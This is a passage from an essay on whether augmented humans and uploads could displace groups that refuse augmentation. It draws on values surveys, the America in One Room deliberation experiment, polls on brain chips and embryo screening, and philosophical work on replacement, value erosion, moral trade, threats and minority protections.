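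The divergence has slowed. In 33 countries with data for three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but no further by the 2010s. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started fieldwork in December 2025. Some countries' results are out, including those published by the Greek organisation diaNEOsis, but results from one country cannot show whether the spread between countries has changed.

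Talhelm suggests that modernisation gives people resources that they use according to values they already hold. He looked for this in China, where rice farming made villages share irrigation and labour more than wheat farming did. He treated low divorce rates, few people living alone and many three-generation households as signs of collectivism. The correlation between these signs and a province's history of rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. The rice provinces' economies had grown slightly faster, which should have made them more individualistic according to the older theory. China has only about 30 provinces, so part of the rise may be due to chance. Talhelm also accepts that modernisation has reduced some differences, since birth rates have fallen almost everywhere and many languages have died out. If augmentation also gave people resources that they used according to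 their existing values, groups that all adopted it could still grow further apart.

However, people within a country hold different values, and those who would augment live in the same country as those who would abstain. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. Their 40 questions leave out many values, and the samples may miss small minorities, including indigenous peoples.

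### A weekend of discussion

People answering a survey may never have thought much about the question, and they might agree more if they did. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment called America in One Room, which brought a random sample of 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, with trained moderators and briefing papers that argued both sides, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same survey questions.

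Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of the proposals, and by the end of the weekend they were significantly closer on 20 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democrats moved less in the same direction, with their opposition rising from 58 to 75 per cent. The gap between the two parties' averages shrank from 3.75 to 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants moved to the right on the economy, on average. The parties came no closer on a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy.

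After ten months, participants' opinions had moved most of the way back, and Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found no clear lasting effect after accounting for changes in the control group. Voting intentions still differed after a year. The gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump was 28.2 percentage points among participants and 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to participants' greater engagement with politics.

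The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news in the middle of an election campaign. Agreement produced by discussion may therefore last only as long as people keep hearing both sides, and members of a community that limits contact with outsiders would not. The proposals were also about policy, where people with the same aims can disagree because they expect different results. A weekend with experts can correct a mistaken estimate of what refugees cost, but it is less likely to change someone's belief that God forbids editing an embryo.

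### Small differences pursued to extremes

People's values might diverge if they reflected for much longer and had much more power. Yudkowsky and others fear that a very powerful AI whose values differed only slightly from human ones would create a future that people would find worthless. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument should not also apply between one human and another.

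One argument is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices because people formed both from the same everyday cases. Someone with much more power can choose from a far larger range of possibilities, most of them unlike anything people have met before, and the agreement may not extend that far. If each side then picks whatever its own values rank highest, the other side may see nothing good in the result.

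Suppose the augmenters choose the city they rate highest out of 1,000 possible cities, and the abstainers' ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with theirs. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chosen city will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average for the augmenters and about 2.9 for the abstainers, so the abstainers should be nearly as pleased. Choosing from a million cities would not change that proportion. But if the correlation fell to zero for cities unlike any that exist, the abstainers would like the chosen city no better than one picked at random. A small difference in values therefore matters little unless the two groups disagree much more about unfamiliar cases.

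Carlsmith gives examples in which differences in values that matter little today seem to matter much more when people have unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Today they might support many of the same charities. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions over which kind of pleasure is best.

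He expects many people would do fairly well with such power and thinks several steps of the argument are open to question, so he does not conclude that most people would ruin the future by one another's standards. He objects that people who rely on humans converging after reflection have not defended that convenient belief.

A reader's comment reproduced with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* disputes a related claim that adding powerful beings with different values makes the world worse for everyone else. The commenter argues that ordinary population growth would then also make the world worse, but doubts that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This objection is sound as long as people gain from one another's work, so it would not apply to abstainers whose work the augmenters no longer needed.

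### The case for moral convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that most reasons for expecting agreement are weak. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are really about facts. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, and once everyone has as much health and wealth as they can use, they have to decide what to use them for, which their values disagree on.

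Some of today's agreement on values also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church allowed men to have several wives until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Groups that no longer depended on their neighbours' approval might show more of their differences, or develop new ones.

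The abolition of slavery and the advance of women's rights may suggest that humanity is moving towards a shared and better morality, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people brought up with modern values will naturally see such changes as improvements. The trend could instead have come from which societies happened to industrialise first or win the major wars. It could also reflect what industrial economies reward, in which case it may not continue once AI can do most work.

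AI advisers far wiser than any philosopher could correct mistakes in people's reasoning, but rulers can choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now, and anyone can ignore an unwelcome conclusion. Great wealth might make people more generous, since they can enjoy only so much themselves. Billionaires show little sign of this so far, giving away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

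The two philosophers then consider whether there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If there are, they might seem so strange that people would refuse to act on them. If there are none, nothing draws people with different starting points to the same conclusion. The philosophers compare reflection to a walk. People who set off from one spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by only five degrees are 87 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles.

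The comparison holds only if nothing pulls the walkers back together, which is disputed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for agreement close enough for people to bring about nearly the best possible future. Coexistence requires much less. Augmenters and abstainers could disagree forever about what makes a life good and still agree to leave each other alone, or they could trade. Wanting different things may even protect them, as it does in the population models, provided they don't need the same land and energy to get what they want.

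### Minds that no survey can reach

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who can redesign themselves to differ from one another much more than people do today. Some might stay as they are, while others might enhance their bodies or upload themselves and then take on a vast range of forms. Surveys can ask people what they would want after such changes, but respondents answer before making them. Someone's answers about how to spend a thousand years would be of little use if they later removed their capacity for boredom.

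Her answers might not even predict what she would do if she knew herself better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would see the person they might become after long reflection as an undesirable stranger, and would not follow that person's advice.

The questions would also stop making sense for some of these minds, because asking about divorce or obedience in children assumes marriages and childhoods, which uploads might not have. Sampling would fail too. If one upload in a city of a million made nine million copies of itself, a random sample of ten residents would include nine copies on average, and the city's average values would change although nobody had changed their mind. Surveys can measure only the values people hold before augmentation and whether they want to change themselves.

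### Who says they would accept augmentation

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a brain chip that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13 per cent thought its widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 per cent thought it a bad idea, and the rest were unsure. One in five said they would want the chip themselves. Opinion was evenly split on editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, with 30 per cent on each side and 39 per cent unsure. For their own baby, 48 per cent would want it and 49 per cent would not.

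People are much more willing to repair an ability than to improve one. In the same survey, 77 per cent favoured chips that would let paralysed people move. Abstainers who accepted implants as medicine might find it difficult to distinguish treatment from enhancement.

Interest did not clearly grow between 2016 and 2021. In 2016, Pew found that 32 per cent of Americans would want a brain chip and 48 per cent would want gene editing for their baby. By 2021, the chip had become less popular and gene editing had not become more popular, although Pew had changed how it described the technologies. Both surveys came years before China approved the first brain implant for sale.

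Views on gene editing differ greatly with religious commitment. In a 2018 Pew survey, 73 per cent of Americans with low religious commitment thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce its lifetime risk of disease, compared with 46 per cent of those with high commitment. Countries differ even more over editing genes to raise intelligence. When Pew asked people in 20 countries or territories in 2019 and 2020 whether scientists should change a baby's genes to make it more intelligent, a median of 14 per cent approved, but in India 64 per cent did.

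In a survey of 6,823 Americans published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were already using IVF and that a free, safe service could raise their child's chance of getting into a leading university by two percentage points. Thirty-eight per cent said they would be more likely than not to screen embryos by polygenic score, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare for the university entrance test. People under 35 and those with a degree were more willing to screen. Graduates earn more on average, so willingness and the ability to pay may go together, though education is only a rough guide to income.

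Approval depended on the purpose as well as the method. Rémy Furrer and colleagues reported in 2024 that 77 per cent of 1,435 American adults approved of screening embryos for physical illnesses, but only 36 per cent approved of screening for behavioural traits.

### How uptake could tie values to power

If people's values determine whether they augment, augmentation gives more power to some values than to others. Suppose a more religious and a less religious community start with equal numbers and incomes. Then 46 per cent of the more religious community and 73 per cent of the less religious one, the approval rates in Pew's 2018 survey, adopt an augmentation that triples each user's income. The table shows the more religious community's share of the two communities' combined income under these and other assumptions.

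| Uptake in the more religious community | Uptake in the less religious community | More religious community's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 73% | 44% |
| 46%, and all who augment join the other community | 73% | 12% |
| 90% | 95% | 49% |
| 0% | 95% | 26% |

A difference in attitudes of the size Pew found has only a modest effect by itself. It becomes large if a community expels members who augment, or if those members leave because they no longer fit in. The community then loses its highest earners to its neighbours, and everyone who stays is unaugmented.

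When augmentation is cheap and widely adopted, power depends less on values, because nearly everyone gains, whatever they believe. A community that refuses on principle gains nothing and, as the last row shows, falls furthest behind when everyone else accepts. It may also face more pressure to accept. Meyer and her co-authors told some people that 90 per cent of others used a service and told the rest that only 10 per cent did, and the first group was more willing to use it.

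High prices would tie power to existing wealth instead. At what embryo screening costs now, income limits uptake more than belief does.

### What people say and what they do

IVF is a useful check because pollsters asked about it before it existed. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought producing babies this way was against God's will. In 1978, the year of the first IVF birth, more than half said they would use it if they were married and could not have children otherwise. Opposition to the imagined technology had weakened once a healthy baby had been born. By 2023, about 2.6 per cent of American births followed IVF. Far more people accept the technology than use it, because most do not need it and it is expensive.

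Embryo screening shows the same gap between willingness and use, but larger. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents were willing to use it, but the companies that sell it claim only hundreds of clients, in a country where more than 90,000 babies a year are born after IVF. The survey question set aside the main obstacles, which are the price and the need to go through IVF.

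People can also go further in practice than they say they would. In 2012, Hyunkyung Choi and colleagues reviewed American research on prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome. Between 23 and 33 per cent of prospective parents in the general population said they would end the pregnancy after such a diagnosis. Among women who had received one, 89 to 97 per cent did so. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since many people who would never end a pregnancy decline the test. Another review that year also found a lower rate, about 67 per cent, among women who had received a diagnosis. Even so, surveys may underestimate how many parents would choose between embryos once a doctor had shown them the test results.

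A religious authority's position does not reliably predict what its followers will accept either. The Catholic Church condemns IVF, but in a 2013 Pew survey only 13 per cent of American Catholics called it morally wrong, about the same as among Americans in general. IVF gives Catholic couples the children they want, as it does Haredi couples. An augmentation that offered abstainers something they already wanted, such as healthy children, could spread among them even if their leaders opposed it, while few might accept a chip for faster thinking.

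## Moral arguments about displacement and its prevention

The fact that a group was displaced does not settle whether anyone has a complaint. The people who displaced the Moriori by killing and enslaving them plainly did wrong. But if abstainers were displaced because their grandchildren took up augmentation to have healthy families, and the last farm closed without a quarrel, it would be hard to say who had done wrong.

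### When displacement wrongs someone

Killing and dispossession wrong particular people, whatever happens to their group's share afterwards. Conversion and slower growth can also be wrongs if outsiders impose them. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists ways to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, including killing, measures intended to prevent births within the group, and the forcible transfer of its children. The invaders of the Chatham Islands prevented births when they forbade Moriori to marry one another.

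Nobody imposes anything when a couple decides that two children are enough, or when a young woman leaves the valley for a city. It would be less clear if augmenters offered abstainer teenagers a free AI tutor that knew each of them well enough to talk them out of almost any belief. Whether this wronged the teenagers would depend on whether they could recognise and refuse the influence, not on how many left their community.

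A group might claim a right to a share of the future population, or only to its members' safety and freedom. Suppose abstainers had a right to remain half of the population. If augmenter couples wanted three children and abstainer couples wanted two, either the augmenters would have to stop at two or the abstainers would have to raise three. People would then have duties about family size that depended on strangers' choices. An abstainer who left the group would reduce a share that the others had a right to keep. The right would also favour groups that were large when it took effect, since a new religion starts with almost no members and could claim only that small share.

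A right to safety and freedom avoids these problems, and international law mostly grants rights of this kind. Under Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the individual members of a minority, rather than the minority as a group, have the right to practise their culture and religion and use their language together with other members.

Safety may still require some share of power. With 0.7 per cent of joint income, the abstainers would depend on their neighbours' goodwill, so their claim to safety could support a claim to protected land or to a veto over some laws. The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends many such protections against the wider society, but few restrictions that a group places on its own members. On his view, the abstainers could ask the augmenters not to buy up the valley, but could not stop their own children from leaving.

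A group doesn't earn anything by growing quickly or slowly. Some people may feel that a group that grows faster deserves what it gains, but Bostrom answers that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, and its victory would still not be a good thing.

### Replacement without a victim

Displacement might make the world better or worse even if nobody has a complaint. Suppose the abstainers gradually die out because they have fewer children, nobody dies early, and a large, contented population of augmenters takes over their land. The table compares four possible generations 250 years from now, scoring each life on a scale where zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

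| Outcome | Abstainers | Augmenters | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 10,000 at 8 | 50,000 at 6 | 380,000 | 6.3 |
| Replacement, same number of people | 0 | 60,000 at 6 | 360,000 | 6.0 |
| Replacement, more people | 0 | 100,000 at 6 | 600,000 | 6.0 |
| Replacement, happier people | 0 | 60,000 at 7 | 420,000 | 7.0 |

On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, replacement is an improvement if there are enough newcomers or they are happy enough. On the average view, only the last outcome is better than coexistence. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. No one in the table has been born yet, and different histories would lead to different couples and children, so nobody in one row would have been better off in another. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On the person-affecting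 view, all four outcomes are therefore equally good, unless the change harms people already alive.

Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, a million augmenters at 1 would be better than any row of the table, although their lives would be barely worth living. On the average view, adding one more contented augmenter at 6 makes the coexistence outcome slightly worse, because 6 is below the average. On a person-affecting view, nobody could object to a policy that made life miserable in 250 years if it also changed who was born.

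The total view also implies that much of what people regard as harmless is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, point out that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility had never fallen below four children per woman. For a total utilitarian, the shift to smaller families has arguably been an enormous loss. By the same reasoning, the abstainers could be at fault for having only two children each.

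The person-affecting view's verdict on replacement depends on what counts as harm to the living. Abstainers alive today want their way of life to outlast them. If a person's life goes worse when her deepest project fails after her death, these abstainers have a complaint against replacement. But the augmenters' wish to grow would then count as well.

These views give no weight to a way of life apart from the people who live it. Someone who thinks the valley's customs have value of their own must add that value to the total. It would have to exceed 220,000, the combined wellbeing of about 37,000 augmenters, for coexistence to be better than replacement by 100,000 augmenters.

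### Value erosion

Competition could also make the whole future worse without wronging anyone in particular. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term **value erosion** for this danger. In *AI Governance* (2020), he starts with AI developers who neglect safety because they are racing one another. He then extends the point to any human value that makes a competitor less effective, since everyone in the race has a reason to sacrifice it. Privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies may be current examples. Although he was writing about AI, he expects competition to help countries and companies with bad values spread, as well as AI systems, so the argument also covers human groups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how other groups must eventually adopt a successful group's advantage or lose their resources to that group.

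Assadi asks whether value erosion would be an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as the end of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Even a good future could qualify if it were far worse than it could have been. Assadi reasons that being good differs from being good at competing. The two may be related, since today's world owes much to evolution and contains many good things, but he sees no reason to expect a perfect match. If the best possible future is many times better than a good one, even a moderate mismatch could mean a great loss of value.

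He leaves open how good a future shaped by competition would be, and writers who have tried to judge this disagree. Displacement can happen without value erosion, just as it can happen without an evolutionary future. For example, the abstainers could be replaced by augmenters who loved music, friendship and their children.

One way Bostrom considers to keep what he values is to prevent people who care only about growth from ever arising. He rejects this because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He also argues that no one could predict every change of character that personal growth, learning or enhancement might cause. Preventing all such changes might require a society that never changed, which he thinks undesirable in itself.

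The other way to prevent displacement is to change what competition rewards. Laws and customs already help determine which kinds of people prosper, so Bostrom thinks it misleading to call such a change helping the unfit. He suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental work, rather than banning it, and subsidising minds that keep their full range of interests. Agents without such interests could still do useful work, provided they did not take over the resources those minds needed.

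In the earlier example, two equally rich uploads earn 5 per cent a year. The investor spends nothing, and the music lover spends a fifth of its income. If the government takes a tenth of the investor's income and gives it to the music lover, both fortunes grow by 4.5 per cent a year and stay equal. But after 250 years, an investor in a country without the tax would be about 3.3 times as rich as either of them. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep up such a policy.

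He stresses that a singleton need not be a uniform or intrusive state. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code with provisions for its enforcement. He also warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. He treats what to promote now as a separate question.

### Whether the remedy is worse

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from disaster and could spend centuries working out what makes a life or a society good before doing anything irreversible. Competition might determine which values prevail before then, so he considered ways to limit it, including international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, similar to laws against monopolies. He acknowledged the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions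 to avoid locking in their values.

Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill overlooked the danger in his own remedy. Values might converge in the long run if competition continued, but Hanson expects them to converge much faster if a central body can regulate competition. He suspects many people want such a body because they are sure they know the best values and fear those values would lose. He thinks MacAskill is less certain, but he doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past. He also doubts that immortal rulers or machines would keep their values, since nations, firms and software can outlast people yet often change.

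The objection is strongest against a body that decides who may have children, because whoever controls it can shape the population that later judges it. It is much weaker against a law that prevents outsiders from buying farmland in one valley. Hanson's forecast also weakens his case for leaving competition alone. If he is right that competition will eventually favour those who explicitly want more descendants, people who would hate that result must weigh the risk of locking it in against the risk of lock-in from restricting competition.

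Assadi is cautious for a different reason. He measures how tractable value erosion is by how much the best achievable effort would lower its probability. If decisions have little influence on history, which is one reason to expect value erosion, that reduction will be small. The effort could also increase other risks. For example, a campaign for world government might reduce the chance of value erosion from 30 to 28 per cent but raise the chance of permanent global tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad and could not both happen, the campaign would do more harm than good. Assadi suggests that cooperation between many powers may be more promising than a single government.

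### Diversity as insurance

Keeping many value groups requires less confidence about which values are best than letting one group displace the others. If a single group shapes the future and has made a serious moral mistake, nobody may be left to point it out. Suppose that each of ten groups has a 20 per cent chance of understanding some important point, independently of the others. The chance that at least one surviving group understands it is 89 per cent if all ten survive, compared with 20 per cent if only one does.

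The Quakers' part in the campaign against the slave trade shows that a small and shrinking group can have a moral insight that others lack, and that others may adopt it. But moral diversity helps correct mistakes only if larger groups listen, or if the group that is right has enough resources to act alone. Diversity also preserves mistakes. A rule that protected every group's customs in 1787 would have protected the slave owners' too, so the argument for diversity supports keeping different views more than keeping every practice.

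### How moral trade works

Groups with different values can also gain by making deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines **moral trade** as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the world's poorest people. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and achieves more of what they care about.

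Even people with opposing views can trade. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of voters used websites to look for someone in another state to swap votes with in a similar way.

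Ord sees trust as the main obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul does not eat meat when she isn't there and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts or a deposit can help guard against broken promises, but they hardly help show what someone would otherwise have done. People who believe that lying and breaking promises are always wrong make good partners, which might help a devout community like the abstainers.

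MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gains from trade could be enormous, because different groups may want different resources, places or times. Sometimes one use of resources can satisfy two views almost completely. If one group cares only about happiness and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both happy and wise. Groups that resemble each other may have less to trade. Two religions that value worship above everything, but worship different gods, have no such compromise, though either could make a deal with people who mainly want to protect nature.

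Suppose the augmenters plan to dam a river that the abstainers hold sacred. The abstainers refuse a gene therapy that would save some of their children, and the augmenters think these deaths are terrible. Each community scores outcomes by its own moral view, and both start at 10. Leaving the river alone lowers the augmenters' score by 2 and raises the abstainers' by 7. Accepting the therapy lowers the abstainers' score by 3 and raises the augmenters' by 6. If they trade these concessions, both end at 14.

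### How threats undo the gains

The augmenters might do better with a threat. Suppose they say they will flood the abstainers' burial ground unless the children receive the therapy, and offer nothing in return. If they flooded it, the augmenters would lose 1 point and the abstainers would lose 8.

| Outcome | Augmenters' score | Abstainers' score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 10 |
| Trade | 14 | 14 |
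| The abstainers give in to the threat | 16 | 7 |
| The augmenters carry out the threat | 9 | 2 |

Once the augmenters are committed to the threat, the abstainers lose less by giving in than by refusing, and if they give in, the augmenters gain more than they would from the trade. The augmenters therefore do better to threaten if the chance of refusal is below two in seven, or about 29 per cent. A reputation for stubbornness would protect the abstainers, but they would fall to 2 points whenever someone tested it. If the augmenters carry out the threat, both communities are worse off than if they had never bargained.

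Weak groups can exploit other people's concerns as well. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat so that others would pay him to stop. The abstainers could likewise refuse treatments they had meant to accept, so that others would pay them to accept.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that threats could destroy most of the value of a future in which many groups bargain. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones. If each unit of resources spent on carrying out threats did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary unit did good, spending 1 per cent of resources this way would more than cancel the good done by the rest. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to people who are willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether all groups would accept a legal system that prevented threats,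 or whether it would last.

Majority rule can also block trade if voters ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend setting aside a small part of all resources for people whose wishes are easy to satisfy. The abstainers would be among the easiest, since they want only one valley.

### How many people should hold power

MacAskill also suggested a simple model of how the number of people who hold power affects the future. It assumes that there is a correct moral view and divides powerholders into three types. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who help others towards enlightenment, hold that view and spend most of their resources on it. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers" care mainly about what happens nearby. If powerholders buy the resources of space at auction, the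 easygoers compete for nearby stars and leave the distant ones cheap. The value of the future is then the bodhisattvas' share of what they and the rivals buy:

value = B / (B + R)

Here B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals, and the value is zero if there are no bodhisattvas. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With N powerholders chosen at random, the expected value is

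½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)ᴺ]

An extended version adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value to zero, for example by carrying out a catastrophic threat. The last column of the table assumes that one person in 100,000 is a destroyer.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
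| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0% |

If very few people hold power, there is probably no bodhisattva among them. Adding people helps until the group is likely to include at least one, and after that it mainly increases the danger from destroyers. The best number depends on guesses, since rough estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. The model also treats powerholders as randomly chosen strangers, but people who seized power together would probably be much more alike.

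The abstainers would gain little from this argument. In the model they are easygoers, so the distant stars would go to the same buyers whether or not the abstainers existed. The model supports preventing a small clique from taking control, but it gives no reason to preserve a small group that wants only its own land.

### Whether unequal augmentation threatens equal rights

Some lawyers want to prevent the gap between groups from opening. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, drafted a treaty that would make it a crime to begin a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. They argued that human rights rest on membership of a single species, and that creating a new species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". The altered people might be the victims, since others could deny them equal rights.

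Annas and colleagues also argued that no scientist or company has the right to make this decision for everyone. They held that only a democratic body representing the whole world should decide, and that until then the burden of proof should fall on those who want to proceed. They allowed that an extreme emergency might justify such techniques. For example, cloning might be justified if a catastrophe had made everyone sterile.

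Part of this already exists in law. *Heritable human genome editing* describes the traditional view that international human rights law forbids reproductive cloning and changes to inherited genes, and cites Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention of 1997. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that this European convention is unusual among binding human rights treaties because it is concerned with the species as well as individuals. The convention binds only states that have ratified it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, but Chinese guidelines against the practice were not binding.

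The proposed treaty would also not cover most forms of augmentation. Choosing among embryos does not alter any genes, and brain implants, uploading and AI agents do not involve pregnancy. A group could therefore become far more capable than its neighbours without breaking the treaty.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan questioned the assumption that more capable people would have greater moral rights. He treats personhood as a threshold that gives everyone who reaches it the same moral status, however far their abilities exceed it. A brilliant mathematician today has no stronger right to life than anyone else, and on Buchanan's view the same would be true of an augmented person a thousand times more intelligent.

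Other philosophers think this threshold may not be the last. Most people think it can be right to harm a mouse to save a person, but not to harm one person to save another. If there is one step in status between mice and people, there might be another between people and much more capable beings. Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that such "post-persons" are possible, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also thinks Buchanan's reply fails, but he is less worried. He argues that ordinary people, who would include the abstainers, might lose some of their protection against permissible harm without the overall distribution of that protection becoming worse.

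The abstainers' safety may depend more on what the augmenters believe about moral status than on which philosopher is right. The invaders of the Chatham Islands needed only guns and a willingness to use them to conquer the people who lived there. Equal moral status also does not guarantee equal legal rights. Most countries do not let children vote because they are thought to lack adult judgement, and augmenters might use the same argument to deny the vote to all abstainers.

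### What the proposals would block

The four main proposals to protect weaker groups work against different routes of displacement. The table assumes that someone can enforce them.

| Proposal | Slower growth | Conversion | Dispossession | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed shares of land, income or votes | Protects resources and influence, not numbers | No protection | Strong protection | Indirect protection, through influence |
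| Protected territory with a right to leave | Protects land, not numbers | No protection for those who choose to leave | Strong protection, including against sales | Strong protection only if others defend it |
| Broad access to augmentation | Helps groups that accept it | May speed it up | Some protection, by narrowing the gap | Some protection, by narrowing the gap |
| Limits on replication | Strong protection | No protection | Some protection, by limiting demand for land | No protection |

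None of the proposals prevents people from changing their minds, and none should if members have a right to leave. A group would have to rely on its own appeal to keep its members.

Guaranteed shares of power become harder to defend as the groups' relative sizes change. From the 1940s, Lebanon gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five given to Muslims, based on a 1932 census. As the Muslim share of the population grew, the formula became one of the grievances behind the civil war that began in 1975. The agreement that ended the war gave each side half of the seats. A guarantee of enough land to live on might cause less resentment than a fixed fraction of power, because the amount set aside would not increase as the larger group grew.

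The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking region of Finland with about 30,000 people, resemble a protected territory. People without a local right of domicile face limits on buying land there, and residents are free to leave. The islands also owe their protection to outsiders, since their autonomy dates from a settlement the League of Nations arranged in 1921.

A right to leave is of little use to someone who has no money or schooling, or who knows nobody outside. When the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from school after the eighth grade, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted. The abstainers could answer this objection by letting teenagers study outside the valley, but more of them would probably leave.

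Broad access to augmentation would most help groups that want it but cannot afford it. It would do little for groups that abstain, except by preventing a few rich families from gaining power over everyone else. If nearly all their neighbours accepted augmentation, employers and schools might come to expect it, so abstainers would also need protection from penalties for refusing.

Limits on replication matter most for uploads. If 10,000 uploads doubled in number every day for ten days before an election, 10,000 abstainers would fall from half of the voters to about 0.1 per cent. The law could cap the number of copies or make all the copies of one person share a single vote. Shared votes would keep the abstainers at half of the electorate, but if every copy is a person with the same moral status as anyone else, each could reasonably object to having a thousandth of a vote. A cap on births among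 ordinary families would be much more intrusive than a cap on copies, and would most affect groups like the Amish and the Haredim.
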